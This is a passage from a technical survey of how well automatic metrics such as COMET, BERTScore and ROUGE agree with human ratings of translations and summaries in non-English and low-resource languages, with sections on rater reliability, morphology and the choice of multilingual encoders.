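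However, these translations are into English, so COMET compared English output with an English reference. The Indian language appeared only in the source, written in Latin letters. High agreement here therefore does not contradict COMET's poor results on romanized output or in Wolof or Fongbe.

The systems also differed greatly in quality, which makes it easier for a metric to agree with human ratings. In Malayalam, for example, Gemma averaged COMET scores of 0.75 to 0.83 across the five kinds of language use, while Sarvam, another model, averaged 0.35 to 0.38. A metric can reach a high correlation on such data just by giving the weakest system's output low scores, even if it can't rank two decent translations.

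### How far the raters agree with one another

The quality of human ratings limits how closely any metric can agree with them. In the African study, both raters scored 300 translations per language. The Pearson correlation between their scores was 0.735 for Kikuyu, 0.406 for Hausa and 0.249 for Zulu. Zulu was also among the languages with the highest-rated translations. When nearly all translations are good, raters have only small differences to judge, and their personal strictness affects the scores more.

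Suppose each rating is the translation's true quality plus a random error, and the two raters' errors are independent and equally large. If the raters' scores correlate at r, a metric that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with a single rater at only √r. This ceiling is about 0.86 for Kikuyu and 0.64 for Hausa.

The next table compares the metrics' results with these ceilings. The comparison is approximate because the ceilings are Pearson correlations and the metrics' results are Spearman correlations.

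| | Ceiling | COMET-22 | SSA-COMET (multi-task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kikuyu** | 0.86 | 0.263 | 0.765 |
| **Hausa** | 0.64 | 0.405 | 0.502 |

SSA-COMET's correlation with human ratings is much lower in Hausa than in Kikuyu, mostly because the Hausa ratings are less reliable. It reaches 79% of the ceiling in Hausa and 89% in Kikuyu. COMET-22 reaches less than a third of the ceiling in Kikuyu, so unreliable ratings can't explain its poor result there. Comparing two metrics on the same ratings is safer than comparing one metric's correlations in two languages.

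The other studies give less information about their raters. *VakyArth* had one rater per language, so agreement between raters can't be measured. The Fongbe evaluators considered themselves fluent speakers, but on average they rated their reading at 3 out of 5 and their writing at 2. Written Fongbe distinguishes many words only by tone marks, which people who seldom read the language may overlook.

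Averaging the scores of several raters raises the ceiling. With k raters whose scores correlate at r, the average has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), and the ceiling is the square root of that. Two raters per translation would raise the Hausa ceiling from 0.64 to 0.76, and four would raise it to 0.86, the same as the Kikuyu ceiling with one rater.

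## Agreement with human ratings in summarization and other writing tasks

Good translations of a sentence tend to be similar because they must convey the same content, but two good summaries of an article can keep different facts because a summary leaves out most of its source. If the reference summary of a flood report gives the number of deaths and a system's summary gives the number of people evacuated, a reader who has the article may accept both. BERTScore compares the system's summary only with the reference, so a correct evacuation figure can lower the score as much as an invented one.

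Raters also judge several qualities of a summary. Coverage is how much of the important content the summary includes, and focus is how much of the summary is important content. Many studies add faithfulness to the article and coherence, which is how well the sentences fit together. These qualities can conflict, since a longer summary may gain coverage but lose focus. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) adds that the task is subjective. A metric that agrees well with human ratings of translations into a language therefore won't necessarily agree well with ratings of summaries in that language.

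### An early result in favor of BERTScore

Koto, Lau and Baldwin made the first systematic comparison across languages in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages*. They took 135 documents in each of English, Indonesian, French, Turkish, Chinese, Russian, German and Spanish, with summaries of each document from two systems. Three crowdworkers compared each summary with the reference, without seeing the article. They used a slider from 1 to 100 to rate focus (how much of the summary's information appeared in the reference) and coverage (how much of the reference's information appeared in the summary).

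Focus and coverage ratings are human counterparts of precision and recall, so the researchers compared focus with BERTScore's precision and coverage with its recall. The table gives Pearson correlations averaged over the eight languages. ROUGE-1 counts shared words.

| | Focus | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, single-language BERT models | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| BERTScore, multilingual BERT (uncased) | 0.72 | 0.76 |
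| BERTScore, multilingual BERT (cased) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| BERTScore, XLM-RoBERTa (large) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| MoverScore, multilingual BERT (uncased) | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| BLEU | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| One human rater | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Koto and colleagues recommended BERTScore with uncased multilingual BERT, which came within 0.01 of the single-language models and works with the same layer for all eight languages. The cased version did almost as well and is safer for Devanagari because it keeps the vowel signs that the uncased version deletes. None of the eight languages uses Devanagari, so the problem couldn't show up in this test.

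BERTScore's lead over ROUGE-1 was only 0.04, and tuning may account for part of it. The researchers chose BERTScore's layers using the same ratings they evaluated it on, but ran the other metrics with default settings. The lead also varied by language; for coverage, it was 0.12 in Russian and zero in Chinese. The comparison with a human rater slightly favors the metrics, because the researchers compared each metric with the average of three raters but each rater with the average of only the other two.

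A bigger limitation is that the raters judged how much information a summary shared with one reference, which is close to what BERTScore measures. A summary that selected different but equally good content from the article would have received both a low rating and a low BERTScore. The high correlations therefore show that BERTScore detects shared content, which is only part of what makes a summary good.

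### Eight languages and four kinds of word structure

In a 2024 pilot with English, Chinese and Indonesian summaries, Forde and colleagues found that metrics trusted in English may fail in other languages. In *Beyond N-Grams*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) object that the pilot covered only three languages and that earlier studies, including the one by Koto and colleagues (2021), gave no significance tests. They calculate that about 400 samples per language are necessary. Detecting a weak correlation of about 0.14 does require that many, but about 14 are enough to detect a correlation of 0.7. The 270 summaries per language in the study by Koto and colleagues were therefore sufficient for its main result.

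Mondshine and colleagues chose two languages from each of four groups, according to how words combine morphemes, the smallest units of meaning:

- **Isolating** (Chinese and Yoruba): most words are a single morpheme.
- **Agglutinative** (Japanese and Turkish): words string together morphemes with clear boundaries, as in Turkish *ev-ler-imiz-de*, "in our houses".
- **Low fusional** (Spanish and Ukrainian): one ending can carry several meanings, as *-ó* in Spanish *habló* marks both the past tense and "he or she".
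- **High fusional** (Arabic and Hebrew): words merge more morphemes, often with unclear boundaries.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro summarized 400 news articles in each language. To widen the range of quality, the researchers damaged a third of the data, for example by reducing words to their dictionary forms, swapping names or inserting an unrelated sentence. Raters read the article and scored each summary's coherence and completeness from 1 to 4.

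The paper reports about 20,000 ratings, but its counts by language add up to 11,500. Counting coherence and completeness ratings separately would give 23,000, which may explain the difference. The count for Japanese is only 188, so its results are the least certain.

Each cell below gives the Pearson correlation with coherence, then with completeness. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

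| | Isolating | Agglutinative | Low fusional | High fusional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ROUGE-L** | 0.19, 0.15 | 0.23, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | −0.23, −0.18 |
| **chrF** | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.09, 0.01 | 0.16, 0.14 | −0.46, −0.38 |
| **BERTScore, multilingual BERT** | 0.09, 0.13 | 0.15, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.13 |
| **BERTScore, language-specific BERT** | 0.13, 0.12 | 0.32, 0.21 | 0.20, −0.03 | 0.17, 0.15 |
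| **COMET-22** | 0.07, 0.16 | 0.23, 0.18 | 0.23, 0.24 | 0.35, 0.24 |
| **Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge** | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.09 |

Mondshine and colleagues conclude that n-gram metrics suit fusional languages poorly, and attribute the negative values to rich morphology. The separate results for Arabic and Hebrew don't support such a general conclusion. These are the correlations with coherence:

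| | Both languages pooled | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ROUGE-L** | −0.23 | 0.06 | −0.26 |
| **chrF** | −0.46 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| **BERTScore, multilingual BERT** | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| **COMET-22** | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

All the negative values come from Hebrew. For chrF and BERTScore, the pooled value also lies outside the range of the Arabic and Hebrew values, which can happen when the languages differ in their average scores and ratings. If Hebrew summaries have lower chrF scores but higher ratings than Arabic ones, pooling creates a negative correlation that doesn't reflect how well chrF orders summaries in either language.

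The Hebrew ratings may also contain an error. The paper reports a mean coherence rating of 3.8 with a standard deviation of 1.1, but on a scale from 1 to 4, the standard deviation can be at most about 0.75 when the mean is 3.8.

Pooling also explains the odd correlation of −0.03 for low fusional languages. Within each language, the language-specific BERTScore correlated with completeness at 0.17 in Spanish and 0.15 in Ukrainian. Spanish was scored with its own BERT model and Ukrainian with multilingual BERT, so the pooled scores were on two different scales.

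### How morphology affects a metric

Morphology can still cause problems. Hebrew writes "and", "the" and "in" as prefixes on the next word, so a word-based metric treats "house" and "in the house" as unrelated words. Splitting words into smaller pieces recovers the shared part. With multilingual BERT's tokenizer, ROUGE-L's correlation with coherence in Hebrew rose from −0.26 to 0.46. Converting words to their dictionary forms instead raised it to 0.42.

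In Arabic, the same changes raised the correlation only from 0.06 to 0.09. In Turkish, ordinary ROUGE-L reached a correlation of 0.34, higher than in any other language in the study, even though Turkish words can be long chains of morphemes. The multilingual tokenizer lowered this to 0.28.

Converting words to their dictionary forms also removes information that raters notice. The researchers damaged some summaries by making this same conversion, so a metric that applies it to its input cannot distinguish the damaged version from the original. The method may improve content matching, but it detects bad grammar poorly.

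An encoder can connect different forms of a word if its training text contains enough of them. In a language with many forms per word, each form appears less often in that text, and the tokenizer often splits rare forms into several pieces. Morphology therefore affects embedding-based metrics too, but more training text and a better tokenizer can reduce the problem.

### Trained metrics on summaries

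COMET was trained on ratings of translations, so its results on summaries are surprising. Mondshine and colleagues gave it the summary and the reference but left the source text empty. They report that its scores correlated with human ratings of completeness at 0.24 in their low-resource languages, compared with 0.15 for BERTScore with multilingual BERT. They recommend trained metrics for such languages.

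However, "low-resource" here means a small share of GPT-3's training data, and the group consists of Turkish, Hebrew, Ukrainian and Yoruba. The first three have plenty of digital text. In Yoruba, COMET's correlation with human ratings was only 0.01 for coherence and 0.06 for completeness, while ROUGE-L's was 0.14 and 0.12. This matches COMET's results for African languages in translation and gives no reason to prefer COMET for a language that its encoder barely covers.

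Casola, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, tested COMET on a separate dataset of German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese summaries. Raters had answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary, such as whether it was grammatical and whether the article supported its content. COMET was again competitive, even in German, where metrics based on language models did badly. One of these metrics, which used the probability Llama-3.2-3B assigned to a summary, had an average correlation of 0.02 in German and 0.27 in Russian.

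Casola and colleagues caution that COMET, unlike the language models, had access to references, and that it could be tested only on the summaries with references. The language models they tested were also small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the Gemini model in *Beyond N-Grams* is now old. Neither study shows how well current frontier models judge summaries.

### Summaries and translations in the same languages

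*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* compares the two tasks more directly with its ITEM benchmark. Two native speakers per language rated news summaries and translations in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Gujarati, and the researchers scored both sets with the same 29 metrics. The table shows which metric of each type agreed best with the raters on individual outputs.

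| | Summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| **Surface metric** | ROUGE | BLEU |
| **Embedding-based, not trained on ratings** | BERTScore | LaBSE |
| **Trained metric** | COMET | BLEURT |
| **Prompted language model** | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 |

The best choice changed with the task, except for DeepSeek-V3, even though the languages stayed the same. On summaries, the metrics agreed with human ratings of focus and coverage better than with ratings of coherence. This is expected of BERTScore, since a misplaced sentence keeps most of its token matches.

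The researchers tried 144 BERTScore settings, combining four encoders with 12 layers and the three scores. Recall from the eighth layer of IndicBERT, an encoder for Indian languages, worked best on summaries. Recall may have worked best because of text length. GPT-4o mini wrote the best summaries in all six languages, and they were always longer than the references. In Hindi, they averaged 268 tokens against 145. Precision, unlike recall, penalizes the additional content even when it is correct. Recall could therefore be the wrong choice in a project where systems add irrelevant material.

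Removing the few summaries rated unusually high or low generally reduced the metrics' agreement with human ratings of faithfulness and focus.

### Stopwords, subwords and word weights

The settings used with an encoder can also affect agreement with human ratings. MoverScore weights words by their rarity and can discard punctuation, stopwords (very common words such as "the") and all but the first piece of each word. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, changed these steps one at a time and recalculated the agreement. Their tests outside English used translations into Chinese, Turkish, Finnish, Czech, German and Russian.

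Sensitivity here is the standard deviation of the correlations across settings, divided by their mean. For stopwords, the settings were no removal and three different lists. Most values were 2% to 4%, or a spread of roughly 0.06 to 0.11 around a correlation of 0.7, but one Russian test exceeded 10%. Stopword removal mostly reduced agreement. Many lists include the word for "not", so removing stopwords can make a sentence and its negation look identical.

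The options for handling the pieces of a word were to keep all of them, keep only the first, or average them. Turkish and Russian, which have many word endings, averaged above 4%, while most other languages stayed below 2%. Rarity weights usually helped in English but did so less reliably in other languages. MoverScore's default handling of punctuation and word pieces was the best choice in only 2 of 16 tests outside English.

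These results have limited relevance today. They mostly concern MoverScore, which few people now use, and the study's summaries were all in English. Preprocessing also mattered less for those summaries than for single translated sentences. However, Chen and colleagues found that BERTScore was even more sensitive to stopwords than MoverScore in Chinese and English.

ITEM compared 48 versions of ROUGE on Indian-language summaries. The version that agreed best with human raters counted pairs of words, used recall and removed stopwords. Removing stopwords can therefore help a surface metric on summaries, even though it usually hurt MoverScore on translations. But ITEM tested stopword removal only with ROUGE, so there is still no recent test of its effect on BERTScore across languages.

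### Comments in program code

Programmers often write comments in their own language next to code whose keywords and names are in English. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, took 500 code files for each of five languages and had five code models each fill in a missing comment in every file, producing 12,500 comments. Native speakers with programming experience rated each comment correct, partially correct or incorrect. They rated 64% of the English comments correct, 47% of the Dutch, 39% of the Polish, 28% of the Greek and 12% of the Chinese.

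BERTScore's averages were only slightly lower outside English, so they did not show most of this decline. Its scores for real comments also overlapped considerably with its scores for random strings of tokens, while most of these strings scored near 0 on BLEU and ROUGE. In another test with many encoders, random tokens from the surrounding code were harder to tell from real comments than random tokens from the whole vocabulary. This suggests that familiar words, such as names in the code, raise the score even when the comment makes no sense.

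High averages could simply reflect poor calibration, so Katzy and colleagues also set separate score thresholds for each language to sort comments into the three categories. Of the comments that BERTScore classified as correct, 1.4% were incorrect in English and 23.3% in Greek.

Part of this gap is due to the models making more mistakes in Greek. Before sorting, 8% of English comments and 45% of Greek ones were incorrect. Sorting reduced the odds that a comment was incorrect by a factor of about 6.5 in English and 2.7 in Greek, so BERTScore was less useful in Greek even after allowing for the higher share of incorrect comments.

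More specialized encoders didn't reliably help. The researchers compared multilingual, language-specific and code encoders and found larger differences within each group than between groups. Giving BERTScore the whole code file as context improved agreement for some encoders and reduced it for others, and the average change was zero. The researchers advise comparing systems only within one language and checking the chosen encoder against human labels.

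### What prevents a direct comparison of the studies

The 2021 study and *Beyond N-Grams* have three languages in common. Both tested ROUGE-L and BERTScore with cased multilingual BERT. Both also had people rate content, called coverage in one and completeness in the other, but their Pearson correlations with these ratings differ widely.

| | BERTScore, 2021 | BERTScore, 2025 | ROUGE-L, 2021 | ROUGE-L, 2025 |
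|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| **Turkish** | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| **Spanish** | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

Both studies cover the same languages, so their designs must explain most of the difference. Koto and colleagues' raters (2021) compared each summary with the reference, whereas Mondshine and colleagues' raters (2025) compared it with the article. The 2021 study also used older systems. Casola and colleagues cite evidence that reference-based metrics can agree less with raters on summaries from large language models, because most of those summaries are good. The artificial errors in the 2025 study were also difficult for the metrics, since swapping two names makes a summary false but leaves nearly all its words in place.

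A correlation of 0.8 in one study and 0.1 in another can't show that a metric works better in the first study's languages. Comparisons of metrics on the same ratings do show that the best metric depends on the task as well as the language. BERTScore did well when raters were asked whether two summaries shared information, but poorly at measuring coherence and detecting incorrect Greek code comments. Rating the same summaries once against the reference and once against the article would show how much of BERTScore's early success came from the question raters were asked.

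## The kinds of encoder available and what each covers

BERTScore users can choose from hundreds of encoders by changing a single setting. An encoder's training objective matters as much as the languages it covers, because an encoder that is good at finding relevant search results can still miss a mistranslated word.

### From one language to 1,833

Single-language encoders use their whole vocabulary and all their layers for one language. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), from a European project that collects web text, provides them for nearly 60 languages. The project skipped languages with fewer than about 250,000 documents in its collection, which excludes most low-resource languages.

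Multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa are the older defaults for broad language coverage. mmBERT is a more ambitious replacement that covers 1,833 languages. *mmBERT* reports that training started with 60 languages, expanded to 110, and added the other 1,723 only in the last stage.

The encoders released in 2026 cover far fewer languages. *NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) presents an encoder for text and images. Its tokenizer needs 6.3% fewer tokens than mmBERT's across 14 target languages, but handles other languages less well. Its tokens can also span several words, so a token-matching metric would compare some phrases as single units, and the effect on scores is unknown. *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 languages and adapts its encoder to Catalan and Spanish. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a compact encoder for 46 languages. It averaged 67.8 on a set of language tasks,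 compared with 70.0 for the small version of mmBERT, which has more than twice as many parameters.

Regional encoders concentrate on related or neighboring languages. AfroXLMR adapts XLM-RoBERTa to African languages and is the encoder used in AfriCOMET and SSA-COMET. AfriBERTa is narrower, covering 11 languages, mostly from East and West Africa, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025). For India, the main choices are IndicBERT and MuRIL. Google trained MuRIL on transliterated text as well as native script, which makes it an obvious candidate for romanized Hindi. However, a program generated much of the transliterated text, so MuRIL may not be prepared for the spellings people type.

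Sentence encoders such as LaBSE, multilingual E5 and BGE-M3 go through a second stage of training so that they produce a single useful vector for each text. Other embedding models start from a large language model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding, which comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

| Encoder | Languages and training text | Scripts | Tokenizer | Input limit (tokens) | License |
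|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HPLT 3.0 encoders** | One language each; web text | That of the language | One per language | Check each model | Permissive |
| **Multilingual BERT** | 104; Wikipedia | Lacks Amharic, Khmer, Sinhala, Thaana and Tibetan | WordPiece | 512 | Apache 2.0 |
| **XLM-RoBERTa** | 100; web text | Most major scripts | SentencePiece | 512 | MIT |
| **mmBERT** | 1,833; mostly web text | 1,895 combinations of language and script | Gemma 2's | 8,192 | MIT |
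| **NeoMME** | 21 in the tokenizer's training text; web text, code and images | Mainly those of its target languages | Byte-level BPE | 16,384 | Apache 2.0 |
| **AfroXLMR-76L** | 76; XLM-RoBERTa plus mainly African text | Mainly Latin, Amharic and Arabic | XLM-RoBERTa's | 512 | MIT |
| **IndicBERT v2** | 23 Indian languages and English; web text | Native scripts | WordPiece | 512 | MIT |
| **MuRIL** | 16 Indian languages and English; web text, Wikipedia, translations and transliterations | Native scripts and Latin | WordPiece | 512 | Apache 2.0 |
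| **LaBSE** | 109; web text and translation pairs | Most major scripts | WordPiece | 512 | Apache 2.0 |
| **Multilingual E5** | About 100; XLM-RoBERTa plus text pairs | As XLM-RoBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa's | 512 | MIT |
| **BGE-M3** | Over 100; XLM-RoBERTa plus text pairs | As XLM-RoBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa's | 8,192 | MIT |
| **Qwen3-Embedding** | Over 100; language model plus text pairs | Most major scripts | Byte-level BPE | 32,000 | Apache 2.0 |

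AfroXLMR, multilingual E5 and BGE-M3 all use XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer, so switching among them won't help with a language that this tokenizer splits badly. Users can download and keep the encoders in the table, but Google's Gemini Embedding models run only on Google's servers. If Google retires one, nobody can reproduce scores based on it.

### What the training objective rewards

Multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and mmBERT were trained to predict hidden tokens from their context. Because this requires an encoder to represent what each position could contain, it learns an informative vector for every token, which token-matching metrics can use directly. But this training does not require the average of a text's token vectors to be close to the average for its translation.

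In *AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025) tested encoders on 59 African languages, using one vector per text. In matching sentences with their translations, mmBERT scored 3.0 out of 100 and BGE-M3 scored 70.0. In classification, where a small classifier learns from labeled examples, mmBERT scored higher, with 48.5 against 40.0, so its vectors evidently contained useful information that cosine similarity alone didn't capture. The translation-matching result is a good reason not to use an untrained average of mmBERT's vectors as a metric, but it is weak evidence of how mmBERT would do in a token-matching metric.

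Contrastive training addresses this problem. The encoder receives a text, its true partner (such as a translation or paraphrase) and other texts, called negatives. If s₊ is the cosine with the partner and sⱼ is the cosine with candidate j, where the candidates include the partner, the loss for that text is:

loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

The constant τ controls how strongly the closest candidates dominate the sum. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the partner's cosine is 0.9. If the only negative is an unrelated text with a cosine of 0.3, the loss is about 0.002, so the encoder learns almost nothing from the example. Adding a hard negative, a similar text that is not the partner, with a cosine of 0.8 raises the loss to 0.32. Encoders therefore learn fine distinctions mainly from hard negatives.

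This loss doesn't grade negatives by how wrong they are, so a translation with one wrong number and a sentence on another topic both count as wrong answers. Training for search can also pair texts that differ in meaning, such as a question and the passage that answers it. Trained metrics such as COMET add human ratings of output quality, which this training lacks.

Another objective is replaced-token detection, in which the encoder learns to spot tokens that another model has swapped in. It has a poor record for whole-text embeddings. The mmBERT paper reports that mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder trained this way, was more than 11 points behind on an embedding benchmark. ModernELECTRA combines the objective with a reconstruction task, but its score of 67.8 comes from tasks with fine-tuning and doesn't show how well its vectors work in a metric.

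### What embedding benchmarks show by language

*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) includes more than 500 tasks, such as search, classification, clustering and sentence similarity, in over 250 languages. The table gives averages over task types for its European and Indian collections and for Uemura and colleagues' African collection. GritLM-7B and E5-Mistral-7B are built on a language model trained mostly on English, and all-mpnet-base is an English encoder.

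| | Europe | India | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Multilingual E5-large-instruct** | 62.3 | 71.6 | 61.3 |
| **GritLM-7B** | 62.7 | 58.0 | 51.8 |
| **E5-Mistral-7B** | 61.9 | 58.4 | 51.8 |
| **LaBSE** | 53.5 | 59.7 | – |
| **all-mpnet-base** | 44.7 | 22.6 | – |

Scores are comparable only within a column. Multilingual E5 has 560 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as either of the two 7B models. The 7B models match it on the European collection but score about 10 points or more lower on the Indian and African ones. Enevoldsen and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, since multilingual E5 is based on XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained for 100 languages. A newer and larger model doesn't necessarily close the gap. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding averaged only 50.5 on the African collection.

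The averages also combine tasks on which the encoders rank differently. On the Indian search tasks, GritLM-7B scored 79.5 and LaBSE 64.3. On sentence similarity, the task closest to grading a paraphrase, LaBSE scored 52.8 and GritLM-7B 27.2. The size of this reversal is uncertain because the collection has only two search datasets and one similarity dataset.

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that is closer to evaluation. It takes English sentences with human translations and makes one controlled change to the English, such as adding "not", swapping who did what to whom, or replacing a word with its opposite. An encoder passes an item if it places the translation closer to the original English than to the altered version. Averaged over three datasets, LaBSE scored 0.879 and the largest Qwen3-Embedding 0.801, where guessing would score 0.5. LaBSE, from 2020, had ranked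 only eighth of 12 models in Enevoldsen and colleagues' main multilingual comparison. Its training on translation pairs with hard negatives is much more like the *ALEE* test than like search.

Accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs in which only one sentence had changed. So even if an encoder accepts 8,192 tokens, its single vector for a long document may not reflect a small error.

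The best encoder also varied by language. On six written varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, most encoders scored 10% to 20% below their overall averages, and some changed places in the ranking. ALEE is most relevant to metrics that compare an output directly with its source. All the alterations are in English, so ALEE doesn't show whether an encoder would detect a missing negation in Romansh. It also includes no human ratings of generated text.

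Benchmarks offer little guidance for most languages. Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, found that 798 of the 1,037 languages on the MMTEB leaderboard had only one dataset. For better-covered languages, they varied the datasets and the averaging method to see which rankings were stable. The best encoder for Hindi depended on the task, as it did for the other four languages they studied closely. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked first in classification and BGE-M3 in matching translations.

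*Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) reports that Google's latest model scores 69.9 on the multilingual benchmark, up from 68.32 for its predecessor. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) also reports a multilingual improvement, driven by classification and translation matching. These average scores don't show whether either model has become better at grading text in a particular language.

### Why a list of languages says little

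An encoder's language list doesn't show how much training text each language had, which can range from a few thousand pages to billions of words. In mmBERT's first training stage, English web text alone supplied 600 billion tokens. The 1,723 languages added in the last stage each generally had less than 200 million tokens available, under 1/3,000 as much. They shared that stage's roughly 100 billion tokens with English and the other languages already included.

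Some of the text may be in the wrong language. The HPLT developers learned from native speakers that much of their Asturian collection was Spanish. Their language identifier also had no category for Serbian in Latin script and labeled most such text Bosnian.

Encoders tend to be more accurate in languages with more training text. Michail and colleagues found that each language's average accuracy correlated with its share of the web text used to train XLM-RoBERTa (Spearman correlations of 0.766 and 0.733 on two datasets). For one encoder with published figures for both training stages, accuracy correlated more strongly with the amount of contrastive data than with the amount of pretraining text (0.638 against 0.340 on one dataset, with smaller gaps on the others). Accuracy was also lower for languages split into more tokens, with correlations from −0.516 to −0.786. These factors tend to occur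 together, so the correlations can't show how much each contributes.

With a fixed number of parameters, more languages at first help one another, but beyond some point average performance falls because they share the same limited capacity. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Vocabulary also uses parameters. Of the 307 million in mmBERT's base version, 197 million are in its token embeddings, leaving 110 million for the rest of the model.

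Covering more languages doesn't always make an encoder less accurate. mmBERT covers more languages than EuroBERT, which covers only 15, but on languages that EuroBERT covers, mmBERT was better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, averaging 77.7% against 71.9%. In Hindi, the scores were 71.1% and 60.6%. Better training data or methods can evidently outweigh the disadvantage of covering more languages.

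Single-language encoders still have an advantage in some languages. The next table shows results from *HPLT 3.0* for dependency parsing, which identifies how the words in a sentence relate grammatically. The scores are the percentage of words linked correctly after fine-tuning.

| | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa | mmBERT | HPLT 3.0, single-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maltese** | 78.2 | 78.5 | 86.6 | 88.5 |
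| **Armenian** | 80.4 | 85.3 | 84.6 | 87.7 |
| **Finnish** | 90.2 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| **Tamil** | 62.9 | 64.9 | 61.1 | 65.0 |
| **Chinese** | 86.1 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 85.8 |

Neither of the older encoders was trained on Maltese, and mmBERT brings most of the improvement in that language. In Tamil, mmBERT does worse than both older encoders. The HPLT encoders differ from the others in training text and design as well as in the number of languages, so their lead doesn't measure how much performance an encoder loses by sharing its capacity among more languages.

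Differences between encoders can be larger without fine-tuning. When tested on picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, the Welsh HPLT encoder was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 87.6% for XLM-RoBERTa and 86.8% for mmBERT. A metric for Welsh might benefit from using the HPLT encoder, although an encoder that does well on grammar doesn't necessarily give synonyms similar embeddings.

### Choosing a layer and a pooling method

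Token-matching metrics usually take their embeddings from a middle layer. An encoder's last layers are specialized for predicting the exact masked token, and earlier research found that intermediate layers worked better for tasks involving meaning. BERTScore defaults to layer 9 of 12 for multilingual BERT and layer 17 of 24 for the large XLM-RoBERTa.

Zhang and colleagues chose these layers using human ratings from WMT's 2016 evaluation, which included no African or Indian languages. The best layer may be different for Hausa or Tamil, or for summaries. Some defaults are guesses. For example, the package uses layer 9 for SciBERT because that is the default for the similar BERT-base, and marks the choice as untuned. An encoder loaded from a file has no default, so the user must specify the layer.

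Koto and colleagues found that one layer of multilingual BERT worked across eight languages, which suggests that the layer doesn't always have to change with the language. But those languages all have plenty of text, and the evidence from code-mixed Hindi shows that an encoder can look much better or worse depending on the layer.

Small tokenizer settings can also matter. Zhang and colleagues report that RoBERTa's BERTScores agreed less well with human ratings after a software update stopped adding a space before the first word of each text. mmBERT has a related weakness because its pretraining didn't mark the beginnings of words consistently. Its developers think this explains its weaker results in identifying names and parts of speech. The same word could get a different token at the start of a sentence than in the middle, so it's worth testing mmBERT before using it for token matching.

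Whole-text encoders need the pooling method they were trained with. Multilingual E5 averages its token vectors, while LaBSE and BGE-M3 use the vector of a special first token. Qwen3-Embedding uses the last token, because each token vector in its underlying language model reflects only that token and the text before it. This also makes its token vectors a doubtful choice for BERTScore, since the vector for "bank" in "the bank of the river" can't reflect the word "river".

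Some models are also designed to take an instruction before the text. Michail and colleagues gave Qwen3-Embedding and the instruction-tuned E5 an instruction to represent every detail. Changing the instruction changes the vectors, so a comparison must use the same instruction for every system.

BGE-M3 can also return a vector for each token and match these vectors much as BERTScore's recall does, a method search researchers call late interaction. Contrastive training makes the token vectors a natural candidate for a token-matching metric, but that training rewarded relevance to a query, not translation quality.

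### Adapting an encoder to a language

**Continued pretraining** runs the hidden-token task on more text in the target language, and the text needs no labels. mmBERT's developers ran the last stage of its training both with and without the 1,723 extra languages. Including them raised question-answering F1 by 12.1 points in Tigrinya and 15.4 in Faroese. Earlier training on related languages, such as Icelandic for Faroese, probably made this learning faster. For metrics, the best evidence of a gain is that AfriCOMET agrees with human ratings more closely than COMET-22 does. Further training in one script can weaken an encoder in another, as happened with Hing-RoBERTa.

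**Adapters** are small components inserted between an encoder's layers. Training changes only the adapters, so the original encoder can still be used for other languages. Adapters can't recover spelling that the tokenizer has discarded, so developers often combine them with **a new vocabulary**.

Purkayastha, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Romanization-based Large-scale Adaptation of Multilingual Language Models*, compared these methods on multilingual BERT. The table shows average F1 for recognizing names in Amharic, Tibetan, Divehi, Khmer and Sinhala, whose scripts were all new to the encoder. Each language had about 35,000 to 220,000 sentences of training text.

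| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Adapters, native script | 15.8 |
| Adapters, romanized text | 33.0 |
| Adapters and retrained token embeddings, romanized text | 41.8 |
| Adapters and a new vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, native script | 43.9 |

Across a wider group of languages, romanized text worked better with 100 or 1,000 sentences, and a new vocabulary worked better with 10,000 or more. The main reason to romanize was to avoid unknown tokens, a problem that XLM-RoBERTa and mmBERT have largely removed. The finding that a new vocabulary can help with as few as 10,000 sentences therefore remains more relevant.

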